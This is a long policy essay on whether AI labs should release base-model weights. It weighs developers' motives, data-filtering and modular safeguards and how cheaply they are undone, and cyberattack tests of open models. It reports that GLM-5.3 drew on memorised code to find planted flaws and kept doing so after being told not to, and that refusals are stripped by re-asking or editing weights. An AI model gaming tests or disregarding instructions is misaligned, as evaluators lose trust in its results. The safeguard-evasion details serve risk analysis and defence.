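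Even if a model is too dangerous to publish, it doesn't follow that the company selling it should be the sole judge. The X user's joke about guns is really about this, since governments that restrict firearms don't usually let a gun manufacturer decide. Anthropic's proposal for outside testing partly addresses this objection.

### Three tests of a developer's motive

Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with the reasons it gives, though they can't know what its leaders privately think. The table shows how a developer would probably answer three questions, depending on its reason for withholding the weights.

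| Reason for withholding | Does the reason stand if every user means well? | Would the developer let vetted people use the base model? | Would it publish a superseded model once stronger ones are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about ordinary users' judgement | Yes | Yes, if they are experts | Perhaps not, if the old model could still mislead people |
| Fear of a few malicious users | No | Yes | Yes |
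| Faults in the model | Yes | Yes, to help find the faults | Yes, with the known faults described |
| Commercial interest | Yes | Not if they might be rivals | Not while rivals could learn from it |

A reason for withholding weights doesn't depend on distrusting users if it would still hold when every user meant well. Amodei's stated concerns about open weights were misuse and "serious alignment problems". The alignment problems would remain even if every user meant well, so distrust can't be his whole reason. In 2020, OpenAI gave harassment, spam, radicalisation and fake grassroots campaigns as examples of misuse, all of which require bad intentions. It also cited its need for income, which doesn't depend on users' intentions.

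The misuse argument is harder to make against publishing GPT-4o. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version. According to 量子位, the coalition pointed out that OpenAI's own August 2024 safety document had rated GPT-4o a low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous action. If those ratings are right, malicious users have little to gain from the model. But the ratings are for an earlier version than the one the coalition wants. They also may not cover the capabilities that others could add by fine-tuning, and newer post-training methods let people add more.

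OpenAI gave vetted people only very limited access to the GPT-4 base model. According to the opening post of *Impressions from base GPT-4*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI gave access "very selectively for research purposes", and it was hard to get. Researchers had to win the company's favour to study the model, which is a poor substitute for an open application process.

Developers have been more willing to give people access to finished models that have dangerous abilities. In April 2026 OpenAI gave a vetted group of vendors and researchers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model fine-tuned for security work and given fewer guardrails. A week earlier, Anthropic had similarly restricted its Mythos model, according to Tech Brew's *Calculated risks*. OpenAI also planned to expand its programme for verified security workers to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. For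 biology, it asks organisations to describe themselves and their intended uses so that it can identify those with a legitimate scientific need, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*.

Giving thousands of vetted users a better tool for finding software flaws fits a fear of a few malicious people much better than it fits contempt for users in general. These programmes also make commercial sense, because the people who pass the checks may become paying customers.

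But vetted users of these programmes don't get the base model. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academics in science and mathematics free use of its most advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the offer did not meet a central request for model weights and training data from researchers who study AI itself. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting the weights helps prevent misuse. That is a fair reason not to hand out copies, because even an honest researcher can have one stolen. It is a weaker reason not to let approved researchers query a base model on the company's own servers, where the company could keep records and end access at any time.

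Companies may have harmless reasons for withholding a base model. Few customers want one, and its output can be embarrassing. The GPT-4 base model sometimes told one tester that they were playing with cursed technology. A company may also fear that detailed access, such as seeing the probability of every possible token, would help rivals copy the model. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons matters most.

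OpenAI has not published the weights of its superseded models GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although anyone can download V4-Pro, which performs about as well as the later and stronger GPT-5. It released the full GPT-2 in 2019, but it had not yet built the stronger GPT-3, so GPT-2 was not superseded at the time. There is little safety reason to keep a text model private when attackers already have a better one. GPT-4o also works with speech and images, so an open text model is not a complete substitute, and a fraudster might value its ability to speak.

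OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving as one reason that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners replied that OpenAI had been switching people to newer models automatically. In October a campaigner posting as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish retired models as an archive, without the training data or methods. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o obsolete but still valuable enough to lock up forever. 量子位 says that OpenAI has not responded to the campaign. Demand for the weights themselves looks small. A petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures that month, while one asking for its weights under a research licence had 472.

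Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, argued that "only control" stood in the way of a release, since Elon Musk's xAI had published models of comparable size. This overlooks other reasons a company might have for withholding weights, including the fear of distillation that the Manhattan Institute reported. Rivals would normally learn little from an old model, but GPT-4o may have been an exception. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI built the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base, releasing GPT-4o's weights would have given rivals much of the pretraining behind OpenAI's best products. That reason weakened when OpenAI moved to a new base for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

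Legal risk is another possible reason to withhold weights. Mishcon de Reya points out that no precedent settles whether a company is negligent if its published weights later enable a large attack. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over GPT-4o's effects on users, and its lawyers would probably have been reluctant to let anyone copy that model without limit.

xAI shows that a company can publish old models and still be slow about it. It released Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it promised to follow with Grok 3 within about six months, as Jiang reported in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. Musk repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). About a year after the original promise, Reddit users were complaining that Grok 3 had still not appeared, according to *Community questions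 Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of their discussion.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again. It has not promised to publish them. Preserving the weights costs little and keeps publication possible, but it leaves the decision entirely with Anthropic.

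The leading closed laboratories therefore look reasonably consistent when they give only vetted people access to dangerous capabilities, but much less so when they keep old models private. Fear of a few attackers can explain the vetting, but it explains little about why old text models stay private. Protecting the business is a more likely reason.

### Self-interest on all sides

Critics usually accuse Anthropic of commercial self-interest, but its position on the July letter is weak evidence that it differs from other companies. Axios noted that Google and OpenAI, which signed, also depend on selling access to closed models. A company gives up much less by signing in favour of other people's open weights than by publishing its own.

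In a 2025 Reddit answer about releasing weights, Altman said he personally thought OpenAI had "been on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different strategy, as Willison recorded. The remark seems to give the critics some support, but Altman did not say that safety had been a pretext. He added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that the subject was not OpenAI's highest priority. The company released gpt-oss that August but kept its "most valuable IP under wraps", according to the headline of Goldman's report.

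An earlier email from Altman shows that a company can have selfish reasons for openness too. In October 2022 he told OpenAI's board he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, before a rival such as Stability did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. The email became public in Musk's lawsuit against him, and Willison (2026) reproduced it. So publishing a model is no better proof of a company's motives than withholding one.

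Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, accuses nearly everyone of opportunism. Open models threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations. Nvidia gains if many companies train and run models but none is large enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models, and academics, including Artzi, need open models for their research. Artzi, a Cornell professor, also works for Google DeepMind. He disclosed this and left Google out of his discussion.

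Artzi still thinks the safety reasons are "not invalid". Trained refusals are not foolproof, but he compares them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. He also sees value in victims being able to hold a company responsible when its model breaks into their systems, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI. When the weights are published, the person running the model may be impossible to find.

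Mishcon de Reya takes the charge against Anthropic seriously but does not fully accept it. Compliance costs could overwhelm small open-source teams while large laboratories absorb them easily, and rules written in the name of safety would then protect the companies that asked for them. Anthropic would address this by exempting less capable models from testing. The firm calls this "the right structure" but says that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. It is harsher about Anthropic's campaign against distillation, because the industry has itself been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

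Its point about China is also good. Anthropic sells models to the US government, so it objects to powerful AI in the hands of the wrong states. That may be sound American policy, but it is a judgement about which governments to trust and can't rest on safety alone.

AI Central's *Cui Bono* finds that Anthropic's three proposals fit its commercial position. Limits on chips and distillation protect the money it has spent on training. Mandatory testing protects that money less clearly, because it would apply to Anthropic's own models too. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many people at companies like Anthropic hold their views on safety "very genuinely". But he also thinks commercial considerations matter a lot as cheaper rivals catch up and the companies seek public investors (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest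 problem*).

Amodei has replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He has also listed decisions that cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos, filtering biology requests very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which is often critical of the company, Zvi agrees that these decisions were expensive but thinks circumstances forced some of them. Critics can point to decisions in the other direction, such as when Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control.

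Costly decisions are better evidence of sincerity than statements are, but they don't show that a particular model is too dangerous to publish, and a financial motive doesn't show that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues, whose report does not depend on selling closed models, also want extra testing for the most capable open ones. Motive matters most where only the developer has seen the evidence. If OpenAI or Anthropic says that tests on an unreleased base model found a serious danger, outsiders have to rely on the word of a company that profits from keeping the model private. They would rely on it less if independent testers could examine the model and publish their findings.

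## Which safeguards survive publication

Filters and monitoring operate outside the model, and refusals come from post-training, so none of them protects a published base model. That leaves pretraining, where a developer can try to stop the model from learning dangerous things. Researchers have made real progress on this since 2025, but anyone with suitable data can still undo the protection at little expense.

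### Filters, monitoring and refusals

A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, and OpenAI warned that some businesses using gpt-oss would need to add their own protections to match those on its products. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says such tools can be valuable but that users can trivially switch them off. A bank that runs a public model for its customers will probably keep the filter on to avoid an embarrassing chatbot, but someone planning a crime will not.

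A base model has not been trained to refuse requests, and people can remove the refusals from a finished open-weight model at little cost, even when its developer designed them to resist removal. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

Some engineers have looked for ways to let users run most of a model themselves while the developer keeps some control. In split deployment, the developer releases part of the network and runs the rest on its own servers, so it can still cut users off. The two parts must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Little is known about how much harder this becomes as the hidden part grows. A developer could also lock a model to particular secure hardware, which few users would have, or release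 it in encrypted form, which is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, compared with 1.6 trillion in V4-Pro-Base.

Casper and colleagues treat these arrangements as possible steps towards an open release, since a user who can't run the whole model independently doesn't really have open weights. They also discuss watermarks, hidden patterns that a developer builds into a model so that others can identify it later. A watermark may help investigators work out which model somebody used, but it can't stop that person from using it.

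### Whether the base is more dangerous than the finished model

If refusals are easy to remove, they matter less than the abilities that post-training adds. A base model may therefore be less dangerous than a finished one, even though it has not been trained to refuse anything.

When a finished model's weights are public, keeping the base model private adds little protection, because the finished weights already contain most of what the model learned in pretraining, along with the reasoning and tool use it learned later. VentureBeat (2025) reported that in August 2025 an outside researcher, Jack Morris, turned gpt-oss-20b back into something close to a plain text predictor. Critics questioned whether the result was a true base model, and Morris claimed only to have approximately recovered the base model's behaviour.

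A base model published alone gives an attacker less to start with than a finished model does. DeepSeek's scores suggest that it may have nearly all of the finished model's factual knowledge, but someone has to pay for the post-training that makes it good at long tasks. A base model is therefore a bigger worry when the danger comes from knowing facts than when it comes from carrying out a long task, such as breaking into a network. However, the cost of post-training is no barrier when an equally strong finished model is public, as V4-Pro was from the day its base came out.

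For deliberate misuse, then, publishing only the finished model is at least as risky as publishing only the base model, and adding the base model to a finished release changes that risk little. The case against publishing base models in particular rests more on the risk of careless use.

### Filtering the training data

Post-training can hide knowledge that a model has already learned. To keep a model from learning dangerous material at all, developers filter documents on dangerous subjects out of the pretraining text.

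*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of filtering training data as a safeguard for open weights. The research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute collaborated on the study, pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text without documents on dual-use biology (biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons).

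The researchers used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents. A simple search then approved any document with fewer than two of these terms, which covered about 92% of the pretraining documents. The strong version of the filter removed all the rest. In the last stage of pretraining, a weaker version instead passed the suspicious documents to a small classifier trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology. This cut the share of documents lost in that stage from about 9% to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

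O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions on harmless material related to biological threats, so they did not test for real weapons knowledge. Some of the questions can be answered without knowing the subject, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, the models rated each possible answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

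The filter did not measurably reduce general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. But it discarded many harmless documents, and the researchers warn that this may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

The researchers then simulated an attack by training the models further on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models withstood when the researchers tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text also quickly undid the suppression, but it did not make the filtered models any better at the biology questions. A developer would therefore have to pretrain an existing base model again to give it the same protection.

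OpenAI also filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, reusing a GPT-4o filter that removes material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with a focus on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. This filter seems to have worked less well. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective, and they suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies that mention filtering don't explain precisely what they removed or how they checked the result, so outsiders can't easily tell why the two filters performed differently.

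Filtering also works better on facts than on attitudes. Other researchers who removed toxic text from pretraining data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a filter can catch, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a criminal's request. They also tried to go beyond filtering by training models on biology papers rewritten to contain errors, but this mostly failed and often made the filtered models better at the test questions.

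### The cost of undoing a filter

Later studies tried to make filters more precise and their effects more durable. A harmless article may contain one dangerous passage, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

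The largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The filtered model got slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not noticeably worse at other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did. This surprised the researchers, since one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

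In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering and trained models to be bad at medicine. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, which lower the prediction loss (the average of −log p), they took one step that raised it on medical documents the filter had removed. The models became worse at medicine in general, not only at predicting those documents, and lost much less of their ability in biology.

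*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use such models in research, and developers typically publish the weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the pretraining data, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on others. They then trained the models on the missing proteins.

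The table shows how much further training the filtered models resisted or needed in order to catch up with unfiltered ones.

| Experiment | Largest model | Subject removed | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9 billion weights | Dual-use biology | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1 billion weights | Medicine | Caught up after 0.1 million tokens |
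| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1 billion weights | Medicine | Caught up after 2.1 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | 3 billion weights | Viral proteins | Caught up after 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, at a cost of $47 to $79 |

O'Brien and colleagues scored their models on test questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well theirs predicted medical papers, so the large gap between their token counts is weak evidence of whose filter was better. The comparison within Glarou and Jaggi's experiment is fair, and there suppression made the filter's effect about 20 times harder to undo.

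All of these amounts are tiny compared with pretraining. The 2.1 million tokens are 0.01% of the number used to pretrain Glarou and Jaggi's model, and the 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the number used to pretrain O'Brien and colleagues' models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would now cost less than $100 in computing, and they call protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem.

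Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable documents and knows how to train a language model. Getting the documents may be the bigger obstacle. According to O'Brien and colleagues, WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce and are fairly harmless, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect because recognising it takes expertise. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how good the data needs to be. The difficulty of getting data would also hinder an amateur more than a state with its own weapons scientists.

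Honest users also benefit from how easily a filter can be undone. A vaccine laboratory that downloaded a filtered base model could train it on the missing virology, using the laboratory's own collection of papers.

It is unclear how these results apply to a GPT-5-class base model. V4-Pro-Base has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model in these experiments. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a bigger effect on larger models, but they said the trend might reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. Studies also disagree on how model size affects the retraining needed to undo a filter. Larger models needed less retraining relative to the size of their pretraining in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but more in Maiwald and colleagues'.

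Developers could resolve some of the uncertainty about safeguards by attacking their own models before release and publishing the results, but hardly any do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test.

### Building a model with removable parts

A data filter leaves the same gaps in the model's knowledge for every user. A developer that wanted one version for a vetted virology laboratory and another for the public would have to pretrain two models, which Anthropic considers prohibitively expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which researchers at AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

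A language model passes text through many layers, each of which contains a block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds several small extra blocks, or modules, to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. If E₁ is the main block, E₂ to E_N are the modules and x is the input, the output is

E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N E_N(x),

where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment on realistic data, training and removal worked as follows:

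1. On general text, the main block is always on and learns from every batch. In a fifth of the batches, one randomly chosen module is also on, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.
2. On virology text, the main block and the virology module are both on. The virology module always learns from the text, but the rest of the model does so only about half the time.
3. After training, the developer deletes the virology module, and much of the model's knowledge of virology goes with it.

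Only the third step has to happen before publication. The developer could keep the full model on its own servers for approved users and publish a copy without the sensitive modules. Someone who downloads that copy can't switch a deleted module back on, but someone who stole the module from the developer probably could. The modules would also be easier to steal than a whole model, since each had only 49 million weights in a model of about 800 million.

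Roland and colleagues measured how much a model had learned about a subject by its compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as an ordinary model does after full training, and 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model halfway through. In a first test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics the researchers wanted to keep, and separately filtered models averaged 0.96.

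The realistic experiment used web text, computer code and scientific papers, plus small amounts of material on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialised code. One GRAM model could roughly replace five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. Its results stayed close to those of filtering as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

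GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be in any real collection of trillions of tokens. When the researchers hid the subject labels on half of the training text, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). A filter treats unlabelled virology as ordinary text, so the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, the virology module has already begun to specialise, and the researchers think it absorbs most of what the model learns from the unlabelled virology.

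They tested only a mild attack, training the reduced models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the knowledge.

Roland and colleagues add in their summary for Anthropic's research blog that larger models fall further behind an ordinary model of the same size on a removed subject, but still know more about it than smaller models do. A very large base model without its virology module might therefore know more virology than a small model that has one. The danger to the public depends on how much a model knows, not on how far it trails its full version.

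The researchers also had not tested how instruction training affects the separation between modules. This matters because most people who download a base model for practical use intend to post-train it. Anthropic had not used GRAM in its production models when the research came out in July 2026, but Amodei cited the work that month, in Anthropic's reply to the open letter, as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

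### When the facts come from outside

A model that hasn't learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A method applied after pretraining reduced this ability, but no defence they tried held up when the model was both trained further and given the abstracts.

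O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this weakness may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right passage can read it without a model. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering may still help when a model can search the web. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, so a model with no knowledge of virology may also search badly. They knew of no direct test of this idea on large models. If it is true, a filtered model would still help an attacker, but less than an unfiltered one.

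In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.ai rate data filtering among the most durable defences, but they advise developers to combine it with others. This is hard to do with a published base model because it has few other defences.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering training data is a better safeguard against biological misuse than against hacking. Finding a security flaw requires reading code closely and working out what it will do with unexpected input, which is also how programmers find ordinary bugs. A developer could remove hacking manuals and attack code from the training text, but removing programming as well would ruin the model for one of its main commercial uses. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive and defensive skill as an open problem.

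Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the subjects that could be removed, but they used text from academic papers and judged success by how much worse the model became at predicting such papers. A model could predict those papers poorly and still be good at finding flaws in software. The researchers acknowledge that dangerous abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from useful ones when the two overlap heavily.

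More generally, Rathi and Radford note that their filter removes text about a subject, but a model may gain an ability from text that never mentions that subject. Post-training makes this worse for hacking, because someone could reward a base model that had never seen a hacking manual for finding and fixing bugs, and it would probably learn much of what it needs to exploit them. A developer deciding whether to publish a base model therefore has to judge the hacking risk mainly by testing how dangerous the model can become.

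## What tests show about cyberattacks and biological weapons

Since July 2026, government bodies and private researchers have found that open-weight models can carry out complete cyberattacks on weakly defended systems. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct because a conclusive experiment would be unethical. In both fields the testers examined finished models, so their results are relevant to a base model only because of what people could build from it.

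### Attacks on simulated networks

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights within days.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to attack. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking the month before. But Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the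 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. Its partial progress might help a specialist who could finish the work but would be of little use to anyone else.

The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model started with a foothold inside the network and had to do the rest alone. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average, Kimi K3 to step 17, and the strongest American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

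One success in ten tries is a rough measurement, since it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Suppose the rate really is 10%. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which passes 50% at seven attempts and 90% at 22. In a simulation, trying again costs only computing time. On a real network a failed attempt may alert someone, and the simulation had no active defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its builders had also deliberately left a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody had told it to and given it a way in.

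Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of this. The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities, so their scores overstate what an ordinary customer of a closed model could get. The scores for open-weight models do not need to be adjusted for this.

UK AISI had already tested the finished V4 Pro, whose base model is public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 Pro did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older. On the simulated network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had never been among the best models at hacking. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

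UK AISI could not tell whether models stalled on the network because they didn't know how to get past a particular step or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. The difference matters when judging a base model, because better post-training could fix the second problem.

Low prices make repeated attempts easier. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

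### GLM-5.3 and the evidence that it matches Mythos

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in stages in August 2026, went further than Kimi K3. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They judged that it was strong at building complete exploits by itself, like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April.

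On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference is 1.5 percentage points. With this many attempts, chance alone would often produce a gap of two points or more, so the two models are level on this test. On 100 tasks from one of Anthropic's own benchmarks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did so in none.

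Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the models. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from publicly known Chrome flaws. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The sessions show how much the models speed up security researchers who know what to ask for, and a beginner might get less from them.

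In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues, who ran the tests, concluded that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", but acknowledged that defenders could use the model too. This conclusion puts too much weight on the safeguards. GLM-5.2 hardly refused anything either, and Anthropic's own team weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by editing its weights, and the edited model could still do most of its normal work. Stronger refusals would have slowed a casual user for a while. The main change in August was that a more capable model became freely available.

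Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so outside tests matter. CAISI had published an assessment on 17 September that found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, ran it through 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment. These results agree with Anthropic's on the main point, and they also put GLM-5.3 well short of the best closed models.

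Irregular found a problem with some tests of this kind. It had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked models to find them. In about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that its researchers reviewed, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was always there. The 80% figure slightly overstates the problem, because in some of those runs memory only confirmed what the model had already worked out.

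Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this, because the code is in the weights. Irregular then told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. Closed models draw on remembered code too. ExploitBench may have the same weakness, since V8 is open source and some models may have seen the corrected code in training.

Memory is less likely to explain GLM-5.3's results in an experiment by Epoch AI. The model was given recent releases of Firefox, each with the public record of later changes to the code, including security fixes that had not yet reached users. Working alone for 12 to 48 hours at a time, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for all six releases between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Each exploit also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on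 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying the same approach against Chrome without success, but warned that a better model might succeed. The two results show that a model's measured hacking ability depends heavily on the target. A developer that had tested GLM-5.3 only on Chrome would have thought it much safer than it was.

### The same base, two months later

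GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as writing that "every gain comes from post-training". Comparing the two models therefore shows the effect of post-training more clearly than comparing the April and August versions of V4 Pro.

In June the finished model built on this base, GLM-5.2, was roughly as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, by CAISI's estimate. By mid-August a new finished model built on the same base had capabilities that Anthropic had been restricting to selected defenders since April. Even careful tests of GLM-5.2 in June would have measured only what Z.ai had taught the base to do so far, and would have underestimated the danger.

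Z.ai achieved this partly by letting the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company also described the model's hacking skills as "emergent", which suggests that they came in part from training it to write better code. If so, another company that only wants to improve its model's coding may unintentionally improve its hacking too.

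This one example is limited evidence. Z.ai is a well-funded laboratory that knows its own base model well, so outsiders would probably have needed longer. Z.ai has also disclosed too little about the cost for anyone to say how many other groups could have afforded it.

### Whether the predicted harm has arrived

A test on isolated machines can establish what a model is able to do, but not what attackers will do with it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and generally favours open models, argued in early autumn that warnings about Mythos had been wrong. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet little seemed to have changed. He even supposed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April, because the additional attacks would have been an acceleration of what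 was already happening.

Then came a wave of serious security flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October". Lambert's answer in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) is roughly "not mostly, but I'm nervous". Lambert still thinks the talk of a cyberweapon was exaggerated, but now thinks that calling the situation "fine" understates how expensive it is to secure so much software at once. When Lambert wrote, the harm had fallen mainly on companies that run large digital products, and public infrastructure had kept working.

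The strongest part of the argument is that an exploit does no harm by itself. To hurt anyone with the Firefox exploit, an attacker would also have to put up a malicious website and get people with the right version of the browser to visit it. Lambert accepts that this is doable and could be serious. Criminals have plenty of experience with these steps, so they are less of an obstacle than the remaining steps would be in biology.

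Black October is hard to use as evidence for either side. More disclosed flaws could mean that defenders were finding more of them, or that attackers were. The count also doesn't show which models people used, and many people who look for flaws have access to closed models. A couple of months is a short time to judge a model that will be permanently available.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

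*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which is still the most thorough public attempt by a developer to find out what attackers could do with its weights. Developers had usually tested open models by measuring how often they refused harmful requests. But attackers can remove a model's refusals, so OpenAI's researchers modified gpt-oss for harmful uses themselves before the company decided whether to publish it.

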